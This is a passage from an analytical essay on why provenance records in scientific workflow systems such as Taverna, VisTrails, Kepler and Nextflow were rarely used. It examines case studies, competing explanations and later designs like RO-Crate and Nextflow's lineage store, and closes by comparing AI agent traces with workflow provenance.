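Students could also tag versions with names. Lins and colleagues found that assignments with more tags had more branches, and inferred that students used the tags to find versions they wanted to return to. This is plausible, but a long or difficult assignment could also lead to more tags and more branches. VisTrails stored the parent of every edit, so the team could have checked how many branches began at tagged versions, but the paper reports only the overall correlation. It also doesn't count how often students opened an old version just to look at it.

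The students used provenance mostly indirectly. When they needed an earlier workflow, they found it through a feature that depended on provenance, so they didn't have to write a query or think of the tree as a provenance record. They were looking at the history of the workflow's design rather than tracing data through a particular run. Because the course used VisTrails, the study can't show how many scientists would have chosen to work this way.

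Lins and colleagues used the same records directly for research. They saw, for example, that students did most of their work in the few days before each deadline, and added and removed more steps when the instructor gave them no example to start from.

### Tracing an error in e-BioFlow

*Provenance Management in Practice* (Ooms, 2009) gives an unusually complete account of a direct query. Ooms, a master's student at the University of Twente, helped develop e-BioFlow, a research workflow system, and built a browser for its provenance records. He tested the browser on OligoRAP, a large bioinformatics analysis that called services on other computers. One run produced a graph of over 300,000 elements and links.

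During some of the runs, a step that merged two XML files failed because it could not read its input. Ooms traced the problem as follows:

1. He found the failed step in the browser and opened its two input files. One was incomplete.
2. He followed the link from the incomplete file to the process that had created it, a remote service that annotated DNA sequences.
3. He looked at the last status check on that service. The service had reported that it was finished, so the workflow had continued.
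4. He then read the notes that the service had returned with the status. They contained an error message, because the service had reached the maximum number of connections to its database.

Ooms reported this to the service's maintainers. They found that a badly configured scheduler was starting the same jobs in several places, which opened too many connections. After they fixed it, OligoRAP ran without further problems.

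The builders had promised that people would use provenance this way, to answer a real question and then make a repair. The record was especially useful because the failure appeared in a different step from its cause. But this is one documented error, and Ooms knew the system and the browser better than any ordinary user could. He also thanked OligoRAP's creator for quick and detailed help during many debugging sessions, so the record did not replace asking someone who knew the analysis.

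Ooms also used the record as a cache. Users only had to mark a step as deterministic. e-BioFlow then queried the record for an earlier run of that step with the same input and, if it found one, reused the stored output. Reusing outputs for three tasks made an OligoRAP run 19% faster. The developer ran this test too, so it shows how much time the feature could save but not how often anyone used it.

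### Performance records in Pegasus and Swift

Deelman, who also led work on the Pegasus workflow system, and colleagues wrote that provenance records could be used to find how many tasks an analysis had, how long they took and where they ran. They don't say who did this or how often. These questions would mostly interest people who operate or improve the system, and answering them means adding up data from many tasks rather than tracing one result back to its sources.

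*MTCProv* describes similar queries for Swift. Its developers worked with Swift users in protein science, earth science and social network analysis to decide what the system should record. The paper says it shows how scientists use the system, but it introduces its examples with phrases such as "Suppose a scientist runs an application script several times", so the queries read as demonstrations even though the data came from real protein-modelling runs.

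Some of these queries would still have been useful. One compares the length of a protein sequence with the time needed to model it, which would help someone plan the next set of runs. Another finds failed tasks and retrieves their memory and processor use. A third traces a dataset's lineage and adds up the running times of all the tasks behind it. The total was about 690,000 seconds, or roughly eight days if the tasks had run one after another. That query needs both the provenance graph and the performance data.

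### Galaxy's histories

Galaxy, a web-based system for biomedical analysis, shows users a history of the operations they have run. A biologist who checks this history to see which setting produced a file is making a small lineage query, though they probably wouldn't call it that. Provenance may therefore have had more everyday use in Galaxy than in any of the other systems.

There are no good figures on how often Galaxy users read their histories. Littauer and colleagues described Galaxy as widely used in its field, but they credited its large set of compatible tools rather than its histories. Alper noted that Galaxy's data types made it easier to search for results by their scientific content, but did not report how many people did so. Galaxy's popularity shows only that many people had a history available.

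### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who used the record | Purpose | Known frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisTrails version trees | 30 students | return to an earlier workflow | repeatedly, over six assignments |
| e-BioFlow browser | the developer | find the cause of a failure | one documented error |
| e-BioFlow cache | the system, in the developer's test | avoid repeating work | one reported experiment |
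| Pegasus performance records | not stated | analyse running times | not stated |
| Swift queries | the developers | show how to analyse runs and failures | a few published examples |
| Galaxy histories | biomedical users, presumably | check earlier operations | not known |

In the cases with a known user, that person was examining their own work. The students had made the earlier versions, and Ooms had set up the run that failed, so they didn't need to learn what the steps meant or match identifiers from another laboratory. They also had an immediate reason to look, and the answer changed what they did next.

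The VisTrails tree and the e-BioFlow cache required no query language, and Ooms found his error by following links on a screen. The Swift queries did require one, and they have the weakest evidence of use by anyone other than the developers. With so few cases, this pattern may be a coincidence.

All the well-documented uses occurred while someone was still designing, running or repairing a workflow, which matches the two stages where Alper saw the most use. None involves a scientist at another laboratory using a stored record to check or reproduce a published result years later, although builders most often cited reproducing results as their reason for recording provenance.

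## Why did so much recorded lineage go unused?

There are six main explanations for why people rarely used provenance. Some apply to scientists who never recorded any, and others to scientists who had records but did not use them. A good explanation should also fit the known exceptions, in which people used provenance while still designing, running or repairing their own workflows.

### Costs and benefits fell on different people

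Chapman and Rosenthal (2011), in *Provenance Needs Incentives for Everyone*, describe what happened when a US military sponsor asked their employer, the MITRE Corporation, to provide provenance services. The sponsor's staff collected information and turned it into threat assessments, using a variety of software. The paper gives names to five of the participants, and proposes a reward that might persuade each of them to take part:

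| Participant | Role | Proposed reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | produces the original observations | a display showing her manager which missions used her data | never took part |
| Betty | finds and collates data for the analysts | a better search tool, for example by source and the source's past accuracy | no success reported |
| Carl | writes software that prepares the data for analysts | a way to advertise his expertise | used provenance, but to trace errors |
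| Doug | analyses the data and writes threat assessments | automatic citations of his sources | no success reported |
| Ernie | the organisation, which would have to pay for the infrastructure | automatic audit records | installed and maintained a system to help with its reports |

At first, nobody recorded any provenance. The programme manager had clearly required it, and all the participants agreed that it "would be cool", but none considered it important enough to spend time or money on. Chapman and Rosenthal explain that, in general, each user may have to install or even write a connector to the provenance system, enter some information by hand and help pay for the infrastructure.

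Two participants hadn't wanted a provenance system for its own sake, but joined once they got something else in return. Ernie had to produce "After Action Reports", which assessed the methods and sources used in a particular situation, and was willing to run a provenance system that made them easier to write. Carl's software combined data from many systems whose inner workings he couldn't see, and he liked being able to trace errors from one system to the next. Chapman and Rosenthal called Alice their one disappointment, because a robust record depended on her and they had found no reward that worked.

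The underlying problem is that people weigh their own effort against their own benefits. Suppose recording takes Alice, Betty, Carl and Doug an hour each per week and saves Ernie ten hours of writing reports. The organisation gains six hours overall, but four of the five people lose time. A mandate could solve this if it came with money or time to do the work. According to Chapman and Rosenthal, mandates for provenance were often unfunded, and organisations had become expert at appearing to comply without providing anything useful. Their example is the US Department of Defense, whose 2003 data strategy called for the pedigree of each data asset to be known.

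Science has a similar division. The biologist who turns a program into a Taverna step does the work, while the person who benefits may be a stranger checking the published result years later. This explanation also fits the known uses. The students who returned to earlier versions in VisTrails and the developer who traced an error in e-BioFlow all benefited from their own records. Chapman and Rosenthal make a similar point about the scientists who adopted provenance early, who already tracked their experiments by hand and so accepted a restricted set of programs in exchange for automatic tracking.

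The effort of recording lineage may have fallen on people who didn't benefit from it, but this explains missing records better than unread ones. It could explain why nobody added useful labels to the records Kepler made automatically. It doesn't explain why the people who ran the workflows didn't look at those records, which they could read themselves.

The MITRE evidence is also limited. It comes from one case reported by the researchers who were promoting provenance, and they didn't say how many people took part or for how long. Carl didn't respond to the reward they had proposed for him. If any benefit that a user turns out to enjoy counts as an incentive, the theory can explain every use afterwards but predicts little.

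### The records described executions rather than science

Lineage that takes scientists no effort to record can still do little to answer their questions. Bowers and colleagues complained in 2006 that workflow systems offered little or no direct support for scientists' queries. They argued that builders should start from questions meaningful to scientists, such as which DNA sequences a particular evolutionary tree depends on.

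In the DNA example from Bowers and colleagues, a user cannot easily tell from the log which sequences a tree depends on. The log has 74 rows, each with a port or an actor, a letter for the type of event, a firing number and, for reads and writes, a token number. The first consensus tree depends on seven sequences, but finding them means following token numbers back through four actors, and no column shows which tokens are DNA sequences. Kepler also created a new token whenever an actor passed data on unchanged, so the same sequence could appear under several numbers. Bowers and colleagues therefore tracked data objects separately from the tokens that carried them, and gave each object a type so that a user could ask for sequences or trees.

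Alper found a similar mismatch in Taverna eight years later. In one example, a solar physics workflow looks up active regions on the sun in one catalogue, searches a second for flares near each region, and adds the number of flares to the results. A physicist might want all the results for May 2013 with a search radius of 100. Taverna's record linked each result to the inputs that had influenced it, but did not specify how they had influenced it. The link would look the same whether an input was the search query that retrieved the result or the same data before cleaning.

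Most systems also linked each of a step's outputs to all of its inputs, so a query could return many irrelevant items. Labelling the workflow in advance only partly solved the problem. A designer could label an output as an image of a galaxy, but whether it showed M31 or M33 might depend on the settings for that run.

Much of the record was also about routine work. Alper and colleagues examined 260 workflows from four systems and ten scientific fields. On average, up to 70% of a workflow's steps prepared or organised data, for example by converting formats or filtering out empty results. The remaining 30% or so were steps that a scientist might want to report, but the record would list the outputs of both kinds in the same way. It might also contain the same table several times, because one step had split it into lines and another had put it back together.

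According to Alper, when scientists talked about the provenance of a dataset, they usually meant which database the data had originally come from, which species or galaxies the data covered, what period they referred to and which sources to cite. Most workflow systems did not track this information. Alper describes a pyramid with the raw execution record at the bottom, which is useful to the people who ran the workflow. At the top are the few facts about a dataset that matter to a whole research community, and somebody has to write these by hand.

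This explanation fits the pattern of use well. An execution record shows which step failed and what that step had read, which is what someone needs to repair a failed run. People preparing data for publication have different questions, and Alper found almost no use of the record at that stage.

Scientists may have had few questions about lineage, which is the best objection to blaming the level at which it was recorded. Alper collected the example questions from published research and warned that they might not apply to every project. The report also names a lack of demand from projects as a possible reason. This could be checked in Galaxy or in Wings, a workflow system that describes its data in scientific terms, because both could answer some of the questions that Taverna could not. Alper gives no figures on how often their users asked those questions, but if they rarely did, the level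 of the record was probably not the main problem.

### The chain broke where work left the system

Even a well-labelled record covers only the work that software captured. An emailed scan, a renamed file or a crystallographer's decision to start again leaves a gap. Chapman and Rosenthal point out that such gaps seriously reduce the value of two kinds of analysis.

One use of lineage is finding everything derived from data that turned out to be bad. Suppose Alice reports an observation, Betty copies it into a spreadsheet, Carl's software loads the spreadsheet into a database, and Doug uses the database for a threat assessment. If the observation is later found to be false, an analyst can trace the links from it to Doug's assessment. But if nobody recorded Betty's step, the trace ends at the observation, and the assessment appears unaffected.

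The other is detecting when several confirmations of a fact all come from one source. Doug may have two reports that agree because both rely on Alice. If the path from either report back to Alice has a gap, the reports look independent, and Doug may trust them too much.

A few gaps can break many paths. If each handover is recorded independently with probability *p*, a path with *k* handovers is complete with probability *p*^*k*. When *p* is 0.9, a path with five handovers has a 59% chance of being complete, and one with ten has a 35% chance. But gaps are unlikely to be independent. If Alice doesn't participate, no path reaches her original observation, however carefully everyone else records their work.

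Gaps in recorded lineage do much less harm when a single path is enough. Chapman and Rosenthal noted that Alice could benefit from incomplete evidence, because one link from her data to a successful mission would help impress her manager. Carl needed only the path that led to his error. But an auditor trying to establish that no bad data reached a report needs every path, which is much harder to provide.

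This could explain why the documented uses include repairs and no audits across several laboratories, but not why people left the records of individual runs unread. Many workflows ran from start to finish in one system, where a user could trace a result back to its inputs without crossing any gap. In the MITRE case, the gaps also arose partly because the burden fell on the wrong people. Ernie's reports were patchy because others had not agreed to take part.

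### Queries required a language and knowledge of the graph

Scientists often needed a query language such as SQL to search a stored record, and they had to know what to ask for. Alper notes that without scientific labels, a user could find the solar physics results only by naming the correct ports of the workflow. The user would have to know those names and hope that the designer had chosen them to reflect the data.

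*Understanding Data Science Lifecycle Provenance via Graph Segmentation and Summarization* (Miao and Deshpande, 2018) describes a similar difficulty in data science projects. In its example, a user asks how today's data file led to today's result file. A useful answer would include a configuration file that affected the result but was not on any path between the two files. If a colleague had added that file, the user might not know it existed and so could not ask for it.

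According to Miao and Deshpande, the query languages of popular graph databases could not properly express such requests. Researchers studying script provenance had instead used the programming language Prolog, which Miao and Deshpande considered excessive, pointing out that team members would have to learn another skill. The records could also be very large, and some systems produced dozens of gigabytes within several minutes.

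These projects were a harder case than most scientific workflows because they had no fixed sequence of steps. A Taverna user could at least see from the workflow diagram how the ports connected. Miao and Deshpande tested their own query methods on artificial provenance graphs, so their experiments show how well the methods performed, but not whether easier queries would lead people to ask more questions.

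The known uses fit this explanation, since neither the VisTrails version tree nor the e-BioFlow browser required users to write a query. But users could avoid query languages in other ways too, such as query by example in VisTrails. Alper reports that almost all workflow systems had a panel for viewing what happened in a run, and a developer could have added a button that showed what had led to a result. The query language was therefore an avoidable obstacle for simple questions about a user's own run. The difficulty of query languages better explains why people didn't compare many runs or select results by their scientific content.

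### Services vanished and workflows stopped running

Taverna workflows often depended on web services that other organisations could change or close without notice. In *Why Workflows Break*, Zhao, Gomez-Perez and colleagues (2012) tested 92 Taverna workflows from myExperiment and found that 75% failed, including 91% of those from 2007 to 2009. Hettne, Wolstencroft and colleagues, in *Best practices for workflow design*, cite the same study as finding that "as much as 80%" either could not run or did not produce the same results.

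Hettne and colleagues list four main causes:

- Third-party resources, such as web services, had changed or disappeared.
- The workflow came without example data that would help a scientist understand its purpose.
- The software environment needed to run it was missing.
- The workflow had too little descriptive information.

Zhao and colleagues attributed the decay largely to the third-party resources. They expected their findings to apply to other systems that relied heavily on such resources, so the findings would apply less often to workflows that ran entirely on local programs. The other three causes can be present from the start, since a workflow can lack example data or a proper description when its author uploads it. Hettne and colleagues thought authors could prevent all three by following good design practices.

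Older workflows failed more often, as we would expect if workflows decayed over time, but this doesn't prove that they once worked. Early users of myExperiment may also have uploaded worse workflows. In *Automatic Reproduction of Workflows in the Snakemake Workflow Catalog and nf-core Registries* (2023), Grayson, Marinov and colleagues distinguish workflows that were never reproducible from those that stopped being so, and note that the 2012 study did not analyse how failures related to time.

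Decay obviously makes it harder to run a workflow again, but that is different from tracing an old result. De Roure, Belhajjame and colleagues, in *Towards the Preservation of Scientific Workflows*, provide a notation that makes the difference clear. A workflow *W* depends on a set of services *S* and on databases with contents *D*. Running it on input *d* at time *t* is exec(*W*(*S*, *D*), *d*, *t*). By a later time *t′*, the services have become *S′* and the database contents *D′*. A scientist may then want to do one of four things, possibly with new input *d′*:

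| Goal | Run required |
|---|---|
| update the old results | exec(*W*(*S′*, *D′*), *d*, *t′*) |
| try the current workflow on new data | exec(*W*(*S′*, *D′*), *d′*, *t′*) |
| apply the original method to new data | exec(*W*(*S*, *D*), *d′*, *t′*) |
| confirm the original results | exec(*W*(*S*, *D*), *d*, *t′*) |

All four runs require working services, and the last two also require the original services and database contents. Tracing a result requires only a good record from time *t*, not any of these runs. De Roure and colleagues argued that with a complete and reliable record, a user could "play back" the original execution and query its data dependencies without executing anything.

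One example from De Roure and colleagues is an astronomy workflow that looks for companion galaxies. It gets one list from a public database and another from a web service, then compares the two. If the database closes, nobody can rerun the workflow. But if the system stored both lists during the original run, an astronomer can still see whether a galaxy came from the database, the web service or both. De Roure and colleagues also suggested a compromise for published papers, in which readers would rely on the record for the steps that depended on outside services and rerun only the later ones.

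Decay should therefore have made the records more valuable, since once a service has gone, a record may be the only evidence of what it did. A record with the inputs and outputs of a successful run would also have supplied the example data that some failed workflows lacked. If decay were the only obstacle, we would expect scientists to turn from rerunning workflows to reading the records, but there is no sign that they did.

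Decay could make a record less useful in two ways. According to Alper, most provenance records referred to data instead of containing them, so a record might survive while the files it pointed to disappeared. People also often want to act on what they find, and decay could prevent that. Ten years after the OligoRAP error, Ooms might have found the same cause in the record, but there might have been nobody left to repair the service.

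The workflow system can also disappear. Grayson and colleagues described Taverna as defunct by 2023. Someone with an old Taverna record would need either a working copy of the software or an export in a format other programs could read.

### Few scientists used workflow systems

The simplest explanation is that most scientists never had a provenance record to query. Chapman and Rosenthal wrote that very few people or systems generated provenance, and that those that did were concentrated in the life sciences. They had the impression that only a small fraction of scientists used general-purpose provenance tools. They gave no figures, but their impression is plausible because these tools placed restrictions on users.

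Low adoption could make provenance look even less useful than it was. Suppose, using invented proportions, that one in ten scientists in a field used a workflow system, half of those users' lineage questions concerned work inside a recorded run, and the record contained a usable answer to a third of those questions. Scientists could then use provenance to answer fewer than 2% of the field's lineage questions, even if they consulted every usable record. Several moderate obstacles can together result in very little use.

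The main objection is that low adoption explains why there were few queries across science, but not why scientists who did use these systems rarely queried the recorded lineage. Alper's description of the record as something people wrote and never read was about Taverna, not science in general.

Workflow adoption also grew, and by 2023 Grayson and colleagues described workflows as a "lingua franca" for computational experiments. Low adoption may well explain much of the disuse of recorded lineage before 2015, but it can't explain disuse in fields where scientists now routinely run workflows.

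### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

Records were missing or poorly labelled mainly because few people adopted the systems and the work of recording fell on the wrong people. Scientists who had a complete record of a run more likely left it unused because it contained the wrong kind of information, it was too hard to query, or they had no question to ask.

Decay and broken chains can explain only part of why lineage went unused. A scientist can trace a result after its workflow has stopped running, and can trace it within a single run even if the wider history has gaps. Ernie and Carl both found provenance useful although some of their colleagues had not taken part, so gaps don't prevent all use, at least when someone has a strong reason to look.

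The known uses are less helpful for choosing among the other explanations. In most cases, people had an immediate problem in their own analyses, and any services involved were still running. We would expect some use in those circumstances under almost every explanation.

A trial could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could give one group of scientists ordinary execution records, a second the same records with scientific labels, a third the ordinary records with an easy search tool, and a fourth both the labels and the tool. If labels increased use but the search tool didn't, the lack of scientific labels would be the more important obstacle. If neither made a difference, the scientists probably had few questions or already had easier ways to answer them. No such trial is known for Taverna, Kepler or VisTrails.

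The most informative evidence available is Taverna users' habit of keeping their own lineage in file names and workflow outputs. It suggests that the records' level of abstraction was a problem, because the users chose to keep scientific details instead of lists of executions. But file names took almost no effort to write and may have answered most of their questions, so even a much better provenance record might have added little.

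## Did later designs get lineage used more?

The three main workflow systems stopped getting new versions within a few years of 2015. Kepler's last release was version 2.5, in October 2015, and VisTrails' last was version 2.2.4, in May 2016. Taverna's developers released version 3.1 of its engine in July 2016. The Apache Software Foundation's *Taverna Project Incubation Status* also lists a release of the server software in January 2018 and gives the project's retirement date as 20 February 2020.

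In eScience Lab's *Apache Taverna*, the Manchester group that led Taverna's development gives three reasons for the software's retirement: the project had no funding for core development, the number of rival platforms was growing, and the original team had turned to making different workflow systems work together. None of these reasons concerns provenance, so Taverna's retirement is weak evidence about whether its records were worth keeping.

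Besides Galaxy, scientists could use Nextflow and Snakemake, where a workflow is a text file of code instead of a diagram, or notebooks such as Jupyter, which combine code, results and notes in one document. Taverna's rules for running a workflow strongly influenced the Common Workflow Language (CWL), a standard for describing workflows so that many systems can run them.

Three newer designs help test why lineage was rarely used. If the main obstacle was that records stayed inside one system, packaging them with published results should help. If people saw no benefit from their own records or found them hard to query, having the software read the records for them should help. If too few scientists used workflow systems, tools that record ordinary scripts should help. These tests are rough, because the software and its users also changed in many other ways.

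### Packaging the record with the result

A research object is a bundle of data, workflows and descriptions that scientists can publish or archive together. Taverna 2.5, released in 2014, could export a run as a research object with its provenance in W3C PROV. A later format, CWLProv, did the same for workflows written in CWL, storing the workflow, its inputs and outputs, the intermediate data and a PROV record of every step.

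At least a dozen workflow systems had adopted CWL, but only the CWL project's own reference software supported CWLProv, according to Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023) in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*. They suspected that the format was too hard to implement. It required details of every task, which are hard for a system to supply if it decides during a run which tasks to create.

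Leo and colleagues' alternative, Workflow Run RO-Crate, asks for less. An RO-Crate is a folder with a metadata file that describes its contents and how they relate. The files themselves can be elsewhere if they are too large or too sensitive to include. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) had already announced a format for workflow runs that would simplify CWLProv. The finished version has three profiles, which are sets of rules for what a crate must contain. For the brain-atlas workflow, they would produce the following:

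| Profile | What it describes | Executions in the brain-atlas record |
|---|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | programs that contributed to a result, with or without a workflow | 15, one for each program run |
| Workflow Run Crate | the workflow and its run as a whole | 1 |
| Provenance Run Crate | the whole run and each step in it | 16, the workflow and its 15 steps |

A scientist using a Workflow Run Crate to trace the origins of Atlas X Graphic would find one execution and ten input files. The crate also includes the workflow definition, so the scientist could work out which 11 steps led to the graphic. But the crate would not show when softmean ran or what it produced, unless the workflow listed the atlas among its outputs.

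Five of the six workflow systems that Leo and colleagues describe, including Galaxy, implemented this coarser profile. Only StreamFlow exported the individual steps. The lower requirements probably helped the format spread, but they also mean most of these systems export less detail about a run than Taverna did.

The new format improves the record in other ways. Leo and colleagues checked it against 20 kinds of information that an earlier study had identified as useful, such as parameter values and details of the computer. Their crates, converted from CWLProv, at least partly covered 13 of the 20, compared with eight for CWLProv's own PROV record. Crates from different systems share a structure, so the same query can list every execution in a crate with its start and end times, whichever system ran it.

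Leo and colleagues tested this exchange on a workflow that looks for cancer in images of prostate tissue. They ran it on two systems and got nearly identical descriptions. They then used their tool, runcrate, to repeat both runs from the crates. Both systems had renamed the image files to avoid clashes, but the analysis required an image and its accompanying folder to have matching names. Runcrate could restore the original names because the crates had recorded them.

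The test shows that software can act on a packaged record, at least when the workflow is written in CWL and specifies its software environment. However, the developers ran the test themselves, on a workflow they knew.

Packaging also left some of the work to users. Autosubmit, a workflow manager for climate research, does not track inputs and outputs, so users have to supply them, along with the authors and the licence. Galaxy assembles the crate, but the user has to request it after the run. People who see no benefit in a complete record can still skip either task.

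Gaps between organisations are the hardest to close. In another example, Leo and colleagues combined RO-Crate with the Common Provenance Model, in which each organisation documents its own part of an object's history and links it to the next. In principle, a pathologist could trace a computer's cancer prediction back through the scanned slide to the tissue sample. In the example, the trail ended at the image collection because the team had used a public dataset whose earlier history was not available, although the format could have recorded it.

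Support for packaged records has continued to grow. Galaxy users can export workflow runs and histories, publish them in a repository such as Zenodo, and import them into another Galaxy installation (Galaxy, *RO-Crate specification 1.2 released*, 2025). The nf-prov plugin exports run crates from Nextflow (Chadwick, *New RO-Crate use cases in geoscience, bioimaging, and workflow execution*, 2025).

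These are counts of what software can do. Leo and colleagues also reported that the community maintaining the format had nearly 40 members, but not how many run records scientists had published or how often anyone opened them. No such figures are known from other sources.

Much of the visible activity still concerns workflows rather than runs. *WorkflowHub* (2024) describes a registry that uses RO-Crate to share workflows and can send them to platforms such as Galaxy to be run. In 2021, its crates mostly contained ready-to-run workflows. The registry also gives workflows permanent identifiers, which *An Ecosystem of Services for FAIR Computational Workflows* (2025) says make it possible to "begin to build citation metrics". Such credit might persuade more scientists to publish workflows, but a scientist can cite a workflow without looking at the record of a run.

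*We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) argues that many datasets published on Zenodo and Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models and data, go unused. Run records may be used more or less than datasets, but they have a narrower audience.

### Letting the engine use the record

A workflow engine, the software that runs the steps, can use stored information to avoid repeating work. e-BioFlow did this in 2009, and in Nextflow it is now an ordinary feature. Carpentries Incubator's *Workflow caching and checkpointing*, a lesson for beginners, explains how it works:

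1. Nextflow calculates a code, called a hash, for each task from its inputs, its command, its software environment and any scripts it runs.
2. It stores the task's results in a folder that it identifies by this hash.
3. When the user runs the workflow again with the option "-resume", Nextflow looks for a folder with the same hash.
4. If the folder exists, the earlier task finished successfully and the expected outputs are there, Nextflow skips the task and uses those outputs.

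Suppose a neuroscientist has run the brain-atlas workflow and then changes something. If each align_warp task takes ten minutes, every other task takes one, and the tasks run one after another, the full workflow takes 51 minutes.

| Change | Tasks that run again | Tasks skipped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| picture format in convert | 3 convert | 12 | 3 minutes |
| position of the cut in slicer | 3 slicer, 3 convert | 9 | 6 minutes |
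| a new file for Anatomy Image 3 | 1 align_warp, 1 reslice, softmean, 3 slicer, 3 convert | 6 | 18 minutes |
| a new reference scan | all | 0 | 51 minutes |

Nextflow reruns only the tasks that depend on whatever changed. For Anatomy Image 3, these are the same nine steps a scientist would find by following the provenance graph forwards from a bad scan. Nextflow finds them without anyone writing a query, and the neuroscientist saves 33 minutes.

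Whether an engine reruns a task depends on what it compares. A Nextflow user who asked *Which features of a task must be unchanged for resuming to work?* on a community forum had found that Snakemake was less strict and reused an output if it was newer than the files it depended on. Under that rule alone, changing align_warp's "-m 12" setting would not trigger a new run, because no input file had changed. Nextflow includes the command in its hash, so it would rerun the alignments.

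Nextflow can also repeat work unnecessarily, because by default it checks an input file's path, size and time of last change instead of its contents (Floden 2019, *Troubleshooting Nextflow resume*). If the neuroscientist moved Anatomy Image 3 to another folder and updated the workflow to match, nine tasks would run again although the scan was the same. Floden calls caching essential for any modern workflow manager, but acknowledges that working out why it did not work as expected often frustrates users.

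This frustration leads users to ask why a step ran again, which is a question about lineage. For years, Nextflow kept little information that could help them answer it. Di Tommaso (2025), a co-founder of Seqera, the company that develops Nextflow, writes in *Nextflow Feature Highlights* that it could trace every task and output file internally but typically discarded this information when the workflow finished. He adds that plugins such as nf-prov could save the lineage, but only in separate reports that users could not easily query or combine.

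Nextflow 25.04, released in 2025, added a lineage store that users can search. Seqera's *Getting started with data lineage* demonstrates it on a small genetics workflow with four tasks. The user adds a comment to the last task's script and resumes the workflow. Nextflow reuses the results of the first three tasks and reruns the last one. The user then compares the records of that task's two runs with a single command, and the output shows the added comment. The comment didn't affect the result, but it changed the script and therefore the hash.

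Another command draws the complete lineage of a file as a web page. For the brain atlas, a user could answer the Challenge's query about Atlas X Graphic with this command, without SQL or knowledge of the graph. Users can also pass a stored file's lineage identifier as input to a new workflow, which keeps the two analyses connected. These features remove several obstacles that Taverna and Kepler users faced.

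Nextflow's lineage features help only if the user has switched them on beforehand. In November 2026, they were still experimental and off by default, so a user who first wondered about a repeated step after it had happened would have no records to compare. The lineage store also leaves out failed tasks. The developer who found the database error in e-BioFlow began from a failed step, but a Nextflow user would have to start from the ordinary logs.

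Di Tommaso called lineage one of the features Nextflow users had most looked forward to. He was announcing his company's product and gave no figures, so this is weak evidence of demand. The version in Seqera's commercial platform was also experimental, as Seqera's *Data lineage* notes, and worked only with Amazon's cloud services.

### Recording scripts, notebooks and logs

noWorkflow, which researchers introduced in 2014, records the provenance of ordinary Python scripts. A scientist starts the script through noWorkflow and does not need to change the code. The tool records the script's functions, the versions of the libraries it loads, the calls it makes with their arguments and results, and the files it opens. If a Python script ran the brain-atlas programs, noWorkflow could record each call to align_warp and its "-m 12" setting. It would not record what happened inside align_warp, which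 is a separate program.

noWorkflow removes the work of turning an analysis into a workflow, so it reaches scientists who would never have used Taverna. It helps people reading the record less, because a long list of function calls is no more useful for answering a biologist's questions than a list of Kepler's events. It is unclear whether many scientists returned to the records it made.

The Process Run Crate profile covers programs that a person runs by hand. In Leo and colleagues' example, a user extracts the first ten lines of a file with one command and sorts them with another. The crate describes both commands, and the file they share connects them. Such a crate could preserve the steps that a scientist carries out between two automated runs, if someone or some program writes the description.

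Systems can also build lineage records from logs, without changing how people work. *Towards Ontology Driven Provenance in Scientific Workflow Engine* (Butt, Car and Fitch, 2020) describes Senaps, an engine that runs environmental and agricultural models at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Senaps had no provenance recorder, so its team answered questions about lineage by searching the event logs, which became less practical as the logs grew.

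Butt and colleagues wrote a program that turned 6.29 GB of logs into a searchable record of 4,658 workflow runs and 246,224 step executions. The program left out failed runs, although the team planned to add them to help find the causes of failures. It also left out what happened inside each scientific model, because the logs did not include those details.

Senaps is useful evidence because people were already asking about lineage, and searching raw logs for the answers, before the provenance system existed. However, Butt and colleagues do not report how many questions were asked, and the platform's own team answered them. The new system required queries in SPARQL, a language for searching RDF data. Butt and colleagues presented the ability to hand the work to specialists in web data as a benefit. That could save the Senaps team time, but an ordinary user would still need to ask an expert.

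### ProvCards and the problems that remain

*ProvCards* (Auge, Holitschke and Klettke, November 2026) still listed five open challenges: recording methods were incompatible, records were fragmented, provenance was hard to move between systems, fragments could not be properly stored and identified, and detailed recording took time and effort. Teams at the Second Provenance Challenge in 2007 would have recognized most of them.

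ProvCards make the unit of provenance much smaller. Each card describes one data item, activity, person or organisation and lists its links to other cards. A script, a database and a remote service can each produce cards without information about the whole workflow. Somebody can later collect the cards into a "ProvDeck" and turn them into a provenance graph. An RO-Crate usually describes a complete run or dataset, whereas ProvCards could preserve information that exists before the run or dataset is complete.

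A card can also explain a choice of method. In one example, a program that fills gaps in weather data recommends a method that follows seasonal patterns, but uses straight-line interpolation as a fallback. The card records both methods and that the second was a fallback. A scientist who doubts a temperature in the cleaned data would probably find this more useful than the time the script ran.

Auge and colleagues tested the idea on a Jupyter notebook with two steps, one that fills gaps and one that looks for implausible measurements. They added a cell after each step to create the cards. They could answer 11 of their 14 questions from the record alone, and the other three also required information from the notebook, the file system or the computing environment. All 14 answers were consistent with what the team knew about the workflow.

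Like the queries in the Provenance Challenges, this is a small demonstration by the developers. They did not test how much recording slowed the notebook, whether the method worked on larger workflows, or whether cards could move between systems. The model also relies on cards about the same item having compatible identifiers, so it leaves the naming problem of 2007 unsolved.

### Which designs led to use?

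Caching is the only one of these designs with good evidence of routine use. Teachers include it in beginners' lessons, and Nextflow checks stored results whenever a user resumes a workflow. No figures show how often users do this, and the engine uses only a small part of what a provenance record could contain. Nextflow offered caching for years while discarding most of the lineage, so caching can succeed without giving scientists any record to read.

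The success of caching supports the view that people use provenance when it quickly helps with their own work. The person who runs the workflow saves time the same day and does not have to label data or learn a query language. But we can't tell whether the immediate benefit or the lack of extra effort mattered more.

RO-Crate has produced better records and made them easier to exchange. It may also have led people to read them, but the available evidence covers only software support and developers' tests. Tools such as noWorkflow and ProvCards can record work done outside workflow systems, but there is no good evidence that scientists consult those records either.

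Until 2025, most Nextflow users had no searchable lineage unless they added a tool to save it. The spread of newer workflow systems is therefore a weaker test than it seems of whether low adoption was the main reason scientists rarely queried lineage. A fairer test would turn on Nextflow's lineage store by default and count how often people used its commands.

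## How does recording an AI agent's work differ from recording a workflow?

Nextflow and earlier workflow systems record analyses whose steps someone wrote before the run. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps during the run and calls tools, such as a file reader or a web search, to carry them out. Besides any files the agent created, a run leaves an agent trace, the stored log of its model calls, tool calls and messages.

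A developer can turn an agent's trace into a provenance graph, but the graph is a poor fit for an agent run. An agent run usually has no prospective provenance, because nobody plans the steps in advance. Taverna and VisTrails both relied on the workflow definition to answer queries, and an agent run has nothing equivalent. The same request may also lead to different steps next time, so a second run is poor evidence of what happened in the first. Each model call also takes a long text as input, often the whole history of the run so far, and parts of that text may have had no effect on the output.

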